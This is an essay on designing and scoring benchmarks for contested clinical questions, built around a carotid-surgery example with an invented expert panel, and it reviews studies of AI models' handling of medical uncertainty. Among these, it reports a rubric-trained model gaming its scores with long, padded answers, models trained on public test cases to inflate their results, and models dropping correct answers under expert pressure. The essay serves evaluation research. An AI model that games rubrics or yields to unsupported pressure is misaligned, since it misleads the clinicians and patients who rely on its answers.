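Suppose the case is a 72-year-old with a narrowed carotid artery, the treatment is surgery, and the new fact is that the patient's father had a stroke at 80. Nine clinicians vote as follows:

| | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Credit | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A student who chooses +1 gets three-quarters of a mark instead of none. The rule is also fairer to experts. On this question, a panellist picked at random would score 0.75 on average with partial credit, compared with 4/9, or 0.44, if only the most popular answer counted.

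Fournier and colleagues recommend panels of 10 to 20, with at least 15 for important exams, and say that more than 20 adds little. The method is still used in *Pain Management in Older Adults*, where the votes of 13 geriatricians set the marks. However, Fournier and colleagues treat very wide disagreement as noise and consider questions that produce it not useful. A test writer who followed that advice might drop the carotid question.

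### Always choosing the middle

Partial credit can reward a student who always gives the neutral answer. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test*, rescored an existing test and found that someone who chose 0 every time would have outscored most of the real examinees. They concluded that they could not recommend scoring by panel votes.

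Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) replied in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* that the rescored test had a panel of only eight. They tried the same strategy on three tests with at least 15 panellists.

| Test | Average examinee | Always choosing 0 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 59.3 | 52.2 | 35.8 |
| Neurology | 67.9 | 53.2 | 35.9 |
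| General surgery | 68.1 | 51.7 | 42.6 |

With larger panels, the strategy no longer beat the average examinee, but it still did far better than guessing. On the radiation oncology test, it matched the medical students' average of 51.6. Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that real examinees used the strategy.

They then removed questions whose most popular answer was 0, one at a time. Once these questions made up less than 7% of the test, a student who always chose 0 would score more than two standard deviations below the average, a common threshold for failing. Lubarsky and colleagues admit that the test then rarely checks whether a student can recognise irrelevant information. Custers (2018), in *The script concordance test*, adds that students would eventually learn to avoid 0, which is another way to game the test.

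### Giving credit for mistakes

A more serious objection is that a vote may be a mistake rather than a defensible opinion. In *Experts' responses in script concordance tests*, Lineberry, Hornos and colleagues (2019) asked ten gastroenterologists to answer 15 cases again, nine months after their votes had been used to set the marks for each answer. Their new answers agreed poorly with their old ones (weighted kappa 0.33). After reading each other's reasons, they switched answers in 30 of 150 instances. In another 54, they said they would collect more information before considering the question.

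The votes also failed to show disagreements about treatment. In 118 of the 133 instances where groups of experts agreed on how a new fact changed the case for a treatment, they had disagreed about whether the treatment was suitable in the first place. For example, a surgeon who favours an operation and a neurologist who opposes it can both vote +1 if they think the new fact strengthens the case for it.

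Custers objects to treating the most popular answer as the best one, since many people can believe something false. Because the panel gives no reasons, a student who sides with the minority never learns why their answer lost marks. Custers approves of accepting a range of defensible answers, but would keep the method out of exams that decide a student's future.

Asking experts for their reasons exposes some of their mistakes, and a statistical check can find others. In *Script concordance test issues*, Perdrix, Pinsault and Dionne (2026) had 16 physiotherapy experts justify each of their answers to 21 cases. The researchers flagged 37 of the 336 answers as inconsistent with the stated reason, although the evidence was weak for 20 of them. A statistical check for unusual answers flagged 11, only three of which were among the 37. The statistics also drew attention to one expert whose answers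 and reasons matched, but two researchers independently judged five of those answers clinically wrong.

Partial credit may not make a test better at ranking people. *The psychometric properties of five scoring methods* (2005) compared two kinds of partial credit with three kinds of single-answer scoring on a kidney medicine test and, according to Lubarsky and colleagues, found few differences. The stronger reason to keep the experts' votes is that they show what the experts think.

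Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *ER-Reason*, took the opposite approach with similar questions from emergency medicine. Two physicians answered each question and a third settled any disagreement, leaving one reference answer. The first two chose the same point on the five-point scale only 52.6% of the time, so nearly half of the reference answers depended on the third. The scoring penalises near misses less than reversals, but a model that agrees with an overruled physician still loses marks, whether that physician was careless or had a good reason. The researchers used three physicians instead of the usual large panel because the work was slow and needed specialised knowledge.

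### A reference answer for the carotid question

A test writer can combine features of these methods. The example below uses an invented panel, but the facts about carotid treatment are real.

The writer first describes the patient, a 72-year-old with 80% narrowing of the left carotid artery who has never had a stroke or a temporary stroke-like attack. Scans show no silent stroke and no bleeding inside the deposit, and the narrowing has not changed for a year. The patient is fit, is expected to live at least ten more years and takes all the recommended medicines. A stent could reach the artery easily. At the local hospital, 2% of patients have a stroke or die within 30 days of either procedure. The writer leaves out how the patient weighs a risk now against a benefit later, because a good answer should include that question.

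Next, the panel receives a review of research up to 1 December 2026, including the CREST-2 results and the conflicting American and European guidelines. The writer records the date and exact passage for each source. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) does this for 142 questions on Australian medical rules and uses a program to check whether each quoted passage is still in its source. Even so, one reference answer, on acute rheumatic fever, did not match the current guideline until Epstein corrected it in October 2026.

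The panel has 15 members from both sides of the Atlantic: three vascular surgeons, three stent specialists, four stroke neurologists, three primary care doctors and two geriatricians. They use the RAND/UCLA procedure to rate four treatments privately, before and after a discussion, and write a sentence explaining each final rating. The writer keeps both sets of ratings, the explanations, and each member's specialty and country, but not their name.

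The writer then labels each treatment. "Agreed" means the median is in the top or bottom third of the scale and no more than four ratings fall outside that third. "Indifferent" means the same for the middle third. "Split" means at least five people rated the treatment 1 to 3 and at least five rated it 7 to 9.

| Treatment | Ratings of 1–3 | Ratings of 4–6 | Ratings of 7–9 | Median | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
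| Medicines alone | 0 | 2 | 13 | 8 | Agreed: appropriate |
| Medicines and surgery | 5 | 3 | 7 | 6 | Split |
| Medicines and a stent through the groin | 6 | 3 | 6 | 5 | Split |
| Medicines and a stent through the neck | 1 | 13 | 1 | 5 | Indifferent |

RAND/UCLA would call the last three treatments uncertain. The separate labels show that the panel is divided over surgery and groin stents but not over neck stents. If most of the 13 people in the middle gave as their written reason that no large trial has compared neck stents with medicines alone, the writer should record "not studied" beside "indifferent". The writer can publish the counts alone for ratings that fit none of the three labels.

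### Acceptable answers and disqualifying claims

An answer may recommend medicines alone, surgery or a groin stent, since each has substantial support on the panel. To earn full marks, it must also explain the choice. If graders add up a point for each correct statement, an answer with a serious omission can still score well.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows the problem in training. The researchers trained a small AI model to earn points on medical rubrics. Its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to gain easy points by writing long answers. Deleting the most important advice from an answer lowered its score by only 0.9 points on average, while naming one more relevant item raised it by 7.3.

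The researchers then grouped the criteria so that an answer earned credit only if it met every criterion in a group. They also listed serious failures that cancelled the group's credit. The score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's. An AI model did all the scoring, so the figures do not show how clinicians would have judged the answers.

For the carotid question, the writer can use three groups, each worth one mark:

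- Treatment: the answer keeps the patient on medicines and offers at least one acceptable plan.
- Trade-off: it explains that a procedure may cause a stroke within days and prevent one years later, and asks how the patient weighs these.
- Disagreement: it explains that specialists or guidelines disagree about a procedure for this patient, and gives a correct reason.

An answer scores zero if it makes certain claims, for example that the patient needs an urgent operation, that a procedure makes the medicines unnecessary or carries no early risk, or that CREST-2 showed stents to be better than surgery. The panel should also approve the list of these claims, because otherwise the writer's own opinions could determine which answers fail.

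The writer then adds a question with a settled answer. The patient is the same, but the artery is narrowed by only 30%. Under the American and European guidelines, surgery is an option only when the narrowing is at least 60% or 70%, so the correct answer is medicines alone. The panel rates this question in the same session to confirm that the answer is settled.

A second panel of different people, with the same mix of specialties, rates a random sample of the test's questions. Twenty questions would give only a rough check. If the two panels' labels matched on 14 of them, the true match rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. With 50 questions and the same 70% match, the range would be 56% to 81%.

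Finally, the writer schedules a review for 1 December 2027, or earlier if a new trial appears or one of the guidelines changes. Each version needs a number because people keep using old answers. For example, Ye and colleagues think Anthropic probably reported scores on the original, error-prone answers to MedCalc-Bench when it launched Claude for Healthcare in 2026.

The evidence for these steps varies. In the table, "direct" means that researchers have observed the problem or tested the remedy in medical panels, medical exams or medical AI.

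| Step | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the patient's details | Borgohain and Mariathas found more splits when information was missing | Direct, but only a correlation |
| Date the evidence | Epstein had to correct an outdated answer | Direct |
| Choose a mixed panel | Specialty affected ratings in several panels | Direct for panels; no proof that a mixed panel is more accurate |
| Rate privately twice | Nearly a quarter of the Dutch heart panel's equivocal ratings became definite in the second round | Direct for panels, not for AI tests |
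| Store ratings and reasons | Perdrix and colleagues found answers that did not fit their reasons | Direct, from an exam |
| Use three labels | RAND/UCLA definitions of agreement and disagreement | Proposal by analogy |
| Group the marks and list disqualifying claims | *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Direct for training, by analogy for testing |
| Add a settled question | Epstein uses such pairs | Proposal; effect on hedging not measured |
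| Repeat a sample | Parallel panels often differed | Direct for the problem; the sample size is a proposal |
| Set a review date | Outdated answers and changed guidelines | Direct for the problem; the interval is a judgement |

### Scoring three answers

Suppose three models answer the carotid question. One answer is to have surgery as soon as possible because an 80% narrowing is dangerous. Another is to continue the medicines, with a note that experts disagree about procedures and a suggestion to see a specialist.

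The remaining model recommends medicines alone for now. It explains that surgery or a stent carries a 2% risk of stroke or death in the first month at this hospital but may prevent a later stroke. It also says that the American vascular society would support surgery, while European guidelines call for a sign of higher risk that this patient lacks. Then it asks whether the patient would accept some risk now for that later benefit.

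| Answer | Treatment | Trade-off | Disagreement | Disqualifying claim | Marks | Settled question | Final marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate urgently | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | Correct | 0 |
| Experts disagree | 1 | 0 | 0 | No | 1 | "Experts disagree" | 0 |
| Medicines alone, with reasons | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | 3 | Correct | 3 |

The model that wrote "experts disagree" was right, but it gave no reason and didn't mention the early risk. It gave the same reply about the 30% narrowing, so it loses the mark it had earned. An answer that recommended surgery with the same explanation as the best answer would also score 3.

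A model may fail the settled question because it lacks the medical knowledge, not because it hedges. Testers should publish the marks for both questions so that readers can tell these failures apart.

A grader still has to decide whether each answer meets the criteria. NOHARM's AI grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa 0.80 against 0.78), but it often marked implied advice as missing. The carotid criteria should therefore state whether implied advice counts.

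### Making constant hedging unprofitable

The paired questions work because a model has to treat them differently. Suppose a model cannot tell contested questions from settled ones and says "experts disagree" on a proportion h of both. Even if it gives a perfect explanation whenever it hedges and the correct answer whenever it doesn't, the share of pairs it passes is:

h × (1 − h)

A model that always hedges or never hedges passes no pairs. A model that hedges at random does best by hedging half the time, which passes 25% of pairs on average. Using equal numbers of contested and settled questions also resolves Custers's worry that test-takers will learn to avoid the middle answer, because neither always avoiding it nor always choosing it helps. The correct answers to the settled questions should also vary, because a model could learn to answer "no procedure" if that were always correct.

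Testers should also score what an answer says about the disagreement, not how cautious it sounds. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56, where 0.5 is chance). When a question left out what it was referring to, only 5.7% of attempted answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. A grader who rewarded words such as "may" and "possibly" would therefore learn little about whether a model had identified the problem.

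Publishing the questions also creates a risk that a developer will train a model to recognise the contested ones. Wu and colleagues keep 70% of NOHARM private. To see what cheating would look like, they gave one model the public cases and recommended answers in its instructions, and trained another on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. Epstein likewise withholds 112 of the 142 Australian questions.

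### How many experts, and at what cost

A full panel takes a lot of specialists' time. Fournier and colleagues allow an hour for 60 exam questions, or a minute each. At a minute per rating, one person would need about 6.7 hours to rate four treatments in each of 100 questions. Fifteen people rating twice would need 200 hours, and a two-day meeting would add about 240. Three people rating once would need 20 hours. Either group would need more time if its members also wrote down their reasons.

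Adding panellists improves the label only slowly. When the profession is split 40–20–40, a panel of 15 rates a treatment uncertain about 76% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of nine. The larger panel mainly gives a better estimate of how many specialists hold each view. A writer with limited money might therefore choose nine panellists and spend the savings on a second panel for part of the test.

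Another option is to save the full panel for difficult questions. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes a similar approach to grading, in which a core group of physicians did most of the rating and others added ratings where needed. This made the results less dependent on any one physician.

For contested questions, a core group could rate everything, and the writer could call in the full panel whenever the group's ratings fell in different thirds of the scale. A core group of three is too small. If the profession is split 40–20–40 across the thirds, all three members would choose the same third about 14% of the time, and the writer would miss the disagreement. With five members, that would happen about 2% of the time.

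Five core raters would need about 33 hours for the 100 questions. Sending 30 of those questions to 15 people for two ratings and a one-day meeting would add about 180 hours. The total of roughly 210 hours is less than half the time it would take to send every question to the full panel.

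## What AI models do with contested clinical questions

Existing tests on contested questions are simpler than the carotid example. Most let a model answer "uncertain" or decline to answer, and check whether it does so on the right questions. Models usually commit to an answer too readily. They can also express doubt about the wrong questions, which is harder to notice because the total number of hedged answers may look about right.

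### Five open questions about vaccines

Between July and October 2026, Epstein tested 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on AusClinBench's 142 questions about Australian medical rules. Each model fills in fixed fields, such as a number or a yes or no, and a program compares each field with the reference answer. The form also has an option to decline, which models are instructed to use instead of guessing when the current rules do not settle the question.

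Five of the questions, all about immunisation, are equipoise items, meaning that the guideline gives no directive and the correct response is to say so. Models gave a directive anyway in 115 of 140 answers (82%). Each equipoise item is paired with a question on the same topic for which the guideline does give a directive. Models answered both questions correctly in only 23 of the 140 pairs.

The models left 18% of the open questions unanswered, compared with an average of about 3% of the other 137 questions.

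The results rest on only five reference answers, so an error in one would affect 28 of the 140 results. One general practitioner wrote all five, and the independent review that Epstein planned had not taken place by the October release. No doctors took the test, so nobody knows how often they would also give a directive. The fixed fields also prevent a model from writing that the guideline doesn't address the question but most specialists would vaccinate, which might be the most useful reply.

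Models can also treat a flexible rule as stricter than it is. One AusClinBench question depends on a clause that applies "unless there are exceptional circumstances". Even when given the clause, 13 of the 28 models answered that no exception applied.

Declining often doesn't prove good judgement either. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 20.4% of the main questions and was right on 68.8% of those it answered. It gave wrong answers on 24.8% of all the main questions, a lower rate than ten more accurate models. Epstein values this because software can pass a declined question to a person, whereas a wrong answer looks like any other answer. But nobody checked whether each refusal was justified, and Haiku ran through a different service from most of the other models, which may have affected its refusals. GPT-6 Astra Pro declined only 0.7% of questions and gave wrong answers on only 6.6%, because it had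 learned more of the rules.

### How a reference answer went out of date

One AusClinBench question asks how long an Aboriginal teenager should have preventive treatment after a single episode of acute rheumatic fever that did not affect the heart. The original reference answer, taken from a 2017 review article, was ten years or until age 21. In 2020 the Australian guideline changed the minimum to five years after the last episode or until age 21, whichever is longer.

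Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current rule, and the test marked them wrong. Eight gave the 2017 rule and got full marks. After Epstein corrected the reference answer in October 2026, the test marked 18 of those 19 models right. The other one had also declined the question.

AusClinBench's automatic check of its quoted passages could not catch this error, because the 2017 article still contains the old advice. A test writer also needs to check whether a newer document has replaced the source.

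When many models disagree with a reference answer, that is a good reason to recheck the source, but the majority's answer should not replace the reference. On one billing question, eight of nine models gave the same answer, which contradicted the official source. On a question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation, all 28 models were wrong, and 25 gave the earlier Australian rule.

The correction changed each model's score by only 0.7 percentage points, but it mattered for the study's main question, whether the best model's accuracy is above or below 95%. It raised GPT-6 Astra Pro from 126 to 127 correct answers out of 137. The 95% confidence interval is now 87.1% to 96.0%, which includes 95%, so the result is undecided. If one more mistaken reference answer had lowered the original count to 125, the whole interval would have been below 95%, and the conclusion under Epstein's rule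 would have been that models fail.

### When "uncertain" is one of the options

AusClinBench mostly tests recall of rules. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedEvidence, a test that instead gives models the evidence. It has 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, a non-profit organisation that summarises medical research. The model receives the studies behind a review and classifies an outcome as higher, lower or no different with one treatment than with another.

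It can also choose "insufficient data", meaning no study had enough data to analyse, or "uncertain effect", meaning the reviewers analysed the data but could not reach a firm conclusion. MedEvidence is more precise here than a Task Force I statement, which can cover either situation.

The most accurate of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, got 62.4% of the questions right. Models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower". They did worst when it was "uncertain effect", often choosing a plausible definite answer instead.

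Polzak and colleagues also conclude that models give too much weight to weak studies. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study, taken alone, supported the review's conclusion, but only 41% of the time when none did. This comparison is partly circular, because the team used DeepSeek V3 to decide what each study showed. If it misread the studies, it would probably get the overall conclusion wrong too.

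GPT-5 made a different kind of mistake when Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, asked it 8,530 questions based on Cochrane reviews without showing it the studies. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "no evidence". GPT-5 found 37% of the questions whose correct answer was "no evidence", and when it gave that answer it was right 30% of the time. There were 1,054 such questions, so these rates imply:

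correct "no evidence" answers ≈ 0.37 × 1,054 ≈ 390

all "no evidence" answers ≈ 390 / 0.30 ≈ 1,300

GPT-5 therefore answered "no evidence" slightly more often than it should have, but mostly to the wrong questions. Wang and Chen describe it as expressing too little uncertainty, which fits its poor record at spotting conflicts between trials and observational studies, but not these figures. A tester who only counted the "no evidence" answers would have missed that most of them were wrong.

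The reference answers are also imperfect. GPT-4o wrote them from the reviews' abstracts, and the researchers found that 86 of the 100 they checked were fully consistent with the source.

Models can misjudge weak recommendations even when they come from a guideline. Wang and Chen asked GPT-4o-mini whether evidence supported recommendations from the American Heart Association. The model was right 94% of the time, but 115 of its errors involved the association's weakest class of positive recommendation. The wording of the question may explain some of these errors, since "is this supported by evidence?" has no clear yes or no answer when a panel made a cautious suggestion from limited data.

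### Studies of heroin and bowling balls

A model that cannot judge weak evidence may also accept absurd evidence. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the real treatment in MedEvidence questions and their studies with an invented word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. A model might read a trial that appeared to show a benefit from heroin or a bowling ball. It could always answer "uncertain".

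Without the studies, the nine models chose "uncertain" fairly often. With the studies, they mostly gave the answer the altered text supported. Even when the models had instructions to be sceptical, replacing the real treatment with a false one raised each model's average share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points.

Mo and colleagues also examined how a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, internally represented the word "toaster" as it read a trial of toasters. After about six mentions, the representation resembled that of a real treatment.

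The models were partly doing what they were asked to do, which was to report what the given studies showed. A careful person might do the same and add a warning. Mo and colleagues accept that it is unclear when a model should stop following its sources, but the models' written reasoning seldom included any mention of a problem.

Mo and colleagues removed every question whose correct answer was "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data", so their study does not show how models handle real scientific uncertainty. It does suggest a risk for contested questions, on which respectable sources contradict each other. If a model searches for guidance on carotid surgery and finds only the American guideline, it may recommend the operation without mentioning that European guidelines differ.

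### Overreacting to new facts

In script concordance tests, test-takers judge how a new fact changes the case for a diagnosis or treatment, and a panel's votes determine the score for each answer. The largest study covered here that compares language models on such questions is by McCoy and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, they gave ten models 750 questions from ten data sets and compared the results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 fully qualified physicians.

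OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. A student who always answered "no effect" would have scored 52% to 53% on the three tests that Lubarsky and colleagues examined, although those tests used different questions. The best models matched or beat students on several of the exams but did not match senior residents or qualified physicians.

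Models chose "much stronger" or "much weaker" too often and seldom answered that a fact made no difference. ICT&health's *Study* (2025) reports that models tried to explain irrelevant details that experienced clinicians would ignore. In the carotid example, a model might treat the father's stroke at 80 as a strong reason to operate, even though the invented panel's most common answer was that it made no difference.

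Some of this apparent overconfidence may come from the scale. A model and a clinician could draw the same conclusion but disagree about whether to call the change "stronger" or "much stronger". The panel's votes are also an unstable benchmark, since the gastroenterologists in Lineberry and colleagues' study often contradicted their own earlier answers. Neither point fully explains why models rate irrelevant facts as meaningful.

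University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) says some changes meant to improve models' reasoning made them more overconfident. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, found that o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, scored 58.5%, below GPT-4o's 63.6%. But o3, also a reasoning model, later came first, so this kind of training does not always lower the score.

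All the named models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. McCoy is working with colleagues at Harvard and Stanford on an evaluation of how readily models order tests and how they weigh a patient's risk of death against the risk of disability, according to The Gateway, the University of Alberta's student newspaper. Such an evaluation could show whether a model favours carotid surgery because it gives more weight to a stroke years later than to one this month.

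### Models and a divided panel

At the St. Gallen conference, breast cancer specialists vote on questions where the evidence is unclear, so their votes are a useful record of disagreement. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini Flash 2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on 81 of the 2025 questions, each of which had votes from 61 to 69 experts.

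They measured how united the experts were with a formula that allows for the number of options, k:

consensus strength = 100 × (share of votes for the top option − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

If 55% of the panel chose the most popular option, consensus strength is 10 when there were two options and about 44 when there were five.

The models chose the panel's most popular answer 58.6% of the time, compared with 29.8% expected from random choice. Agreement was below 50% where consensus was weak and between 75% and 100% where the panel was nearly unanimous. As the coin model predicts, a specialist picked at random from a divided panel would also often disagree with its majority, so the models' low agreement where consensus was weak does not in itself count against them.

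One oncologist reviewed the 40 questions on which no more than two models had matched the panel. The oncologist judged that the models' answers omitted or misinterpreted evidence in 18 questions, were defensible in 14, and included a good point that the panel's choice had not reflected in 8. These judgements may be biased because the oncologist knew which answers came from the panel, but some of the errors were specific. For example, a major trial was missing from every model's answers to seven questions about one class of drugs, although one model used the same trial correctly elsewhere.

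The four models also disagreed with each other, choosing the same option on only 29 of the 81 questions. Each model answered each question only once, so some of these differences may be random.

Asking a single model repeatedly is a poor substitute for an expert panel, because a test writer who relied on its ratings to find contested questions would miss many of them. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* repeated a pathology survey in which 24 human experts had given closely similar ratings on 78.3% of 180 questions. When the researchers put each question to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 with five prompts, each model's ratings were closely similar on 83% to 100% of questions, depending on the model and its settings.

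### When an expert objects

In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) studied whether models change their answers after an objection. They asked 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with a passage meant to settle the answer. Each model then reconsidered its answer under three conditions: no objection, an objection from an unnamed assistant, and the same objection from an assistant described as a specialist. The objector gave the opposite answer without reasons.

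After the specialist's objection, all five models in the main test became less accurate, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. A model that is usually right has more to lose than to gain by changing its mind. Write a for its initial accuracy, b for the share of its wrong answers that it changes, and h for the share of its right answers that it changes. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × b − a × h

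In a version where the objector also gave a short argument, 91.8% of GPT-4o-mini's first answers were right. It changed 70.0% of its wrong answers, which gained 0.082 × 0.700, or 5.7 points, but it changed 27.7% of its right answers, which lost 0.918 × 0.277, or 25.4 points. Its accuracy fell by 19.7 points. If 90% of a model's first answers are right, it loses accuracy unless the rate at which it changes wrong answers is at least nine times the rate at which it changes right ones.

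Some newer models also changed their answers under pressure. On a smaller set of 250 questions, accuracy fell by 8.8 points for GPT-5.6 Terra and 4.8 points for Grok 4.5. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever changed its answer, and its accuracy did not fall.

Tang and Lin excluded questions labelled "maybe" or "neutral", so every question had a right answer for the model to keep or abandon. The study therefore measures resistance to pressure, not how models handle contested questions. If a neurologist objects to a model's recommendation of carotid surgery, the model should explain why specialists differ rather than hold firm or switch sides. A model that never changes its answer would do well on Tang and Lin's test, but it might also keep to one answer when the question is open.

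### Matching the response to the disagreement

A model can recommend one option, describe the range of expert views, ask for missing facts or refer the patient to a clinician. The best response depends on what a panel's ratings would show. The table applies this to the carotid example and the invented panel in the previous section.

| Panel result | Example | Suitable response | Mistake to penalise |
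|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 30% narrowing | Recommend medicines alone and say why | Saying that experts disagree |
| Indifferent | 80% narrowing, stent through the neck | Say that specialists see no clear advantage, and whether this is because the option is unstudied | Recommending it firmly, or describing two opposing camps |
| Split | 80% narrowing, surgery | Describe the main views and reasons, and ask how the patient weighs the early risk | Presenting one side as settled |
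| Short of information | "A 72-year-old with 80% narrowing" and nothing else | Ask for the facts that would change the advice | Guessing the facts, or blaming the doubt on experts |

A model should usually ask for missing facts first, because experts who disagree on a question may agree once they have those facts. The facts also help with diagnosis. Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, reports that most of the language models in its study became more accurate when they received laboratory results and scans as well as text. In an emergency, however, a model should tell the patient to get help before it asks anything.

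Referral is appropriate for any of these results if the next step needs an examination, a scan or a procedure. For example, the neurologists who reviewed the memory-test software wanted a doctor to examine the patient's movements, which questioning could not replace. But "ask your doctor" is a poor answer on its own. When specialists disagree, the choice of doctor may decide the treatment, since doctors tend to favour the procedures they perform. A patient considering carotid surgery should know that a surgeon and a stroke neurologist may give different advice, and that seeing both is reasonable.

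AusClinBench and MedEvidence can detect only part of this. Both let a model choose an answer or signal doubt, but neither gives credit for asking a useful question or explaining two opposing views.

### Whether instructions help

Instructing models to admit when a question is open has had limited effect in the studies so far. AusClinBench told models to decline when the rules did not settle a question, but they still gave a directive in 82% of answers to such questions. Polzak and colleagues told models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence, but the models still trusted weak studies too much. Mo and colleagues had another model flag implausible evidence in advance, which made the two models they tested slightly more uncertain, but both still tended to follow the evidence.

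Tang and Lin had more success when they told models to change an answer only if the passage itself supported the change. Across three models, this instruction reduced the number of right answers changed to wrong ones from 171 to 76. It helped less when the objector gave an argument. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, switched to a wrong answer in 24.7% of cases without the instruction and 20.2% with it.

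None of these instructions was to explain who disagrees and why, so a more specific one might work better. Mo and colleagues think developers will have to change how they train models. Training could also make matters worse, since ICT&health reports that some methods meant to make models more helpful have made them more overconfident.

### A clear recommendation or the range of views

Patients and doctors have good reasons to want a clear recommendation. Someone with a narrowed artery has to choose a course of action, even if it is only to keep taking the same tablets, and a list of conflicting opinions can leave a frightened person unsure where to start. Oseledchyk and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which physicians judged the urgency of chest pain more accurately with GPT-4's help. The trial supports giving doctors direct advice when a question has a right answer, but it is weaker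 evidence for doing so when specialists disagree.

The main danger is that people will trust a model's recommendation too much. Oseledchyk and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which clinicians rely on a computer's advice and overlook its mistakes. If a model recommends surgery without mentioning that experts disagree, a busy doctor has no particular reason to look for the other view.

A model's choice also affects far more patients than one doctor's. Suppose 60% of specialists would operate on a certain kind of patient. If they all followed a model that always recommended the majority's choice, every such patient would have the operation, although the evidence had not changed. The variation between specialists was not ideal either, because a patient's treatment depended on which one they happened to see. Ideally, treatment would depend on what each patient wanted, but a model that gives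 everyone the same recommendation cannot achieve that.

The St. Gallen results also suggest that if different models recommend different options, a patient's treatment could depend on which product the hospital bought. Showing the range of expert views would make that less likely.

A model can often recommend an option and also explain that experts disagree. The best answer to the carotid question in the previous section did this, giving the patient a starting point and a reason to choose differently. The disagreement needs to appear beside the recommendation, since a reader who stops after the first line will otherwise miss it.

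Oseledchyk and colleagues propose an experiment on how AI summaries of the evidence affect experts' votes. At a future conference, some panellists would vote as usual and others would first read a summary with links to its sources. The main result would be the change in the spread of votes. A narrower spread would be hard to interpret, as it is after a RAND/UCLA discussion, because the summary might have corrected misunderstandings or simply drawn everyone towards one view.

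It would be more useful to test whether an AI answer helps patients choose the treatment that fits their priorities. Researchers could show the same answer to two groups with opposite priorities, such as carers who cannot risk a stroke this month and people who most fear one in later life. If the answer explains the choice well, the two groups should tend to choose different treatments.
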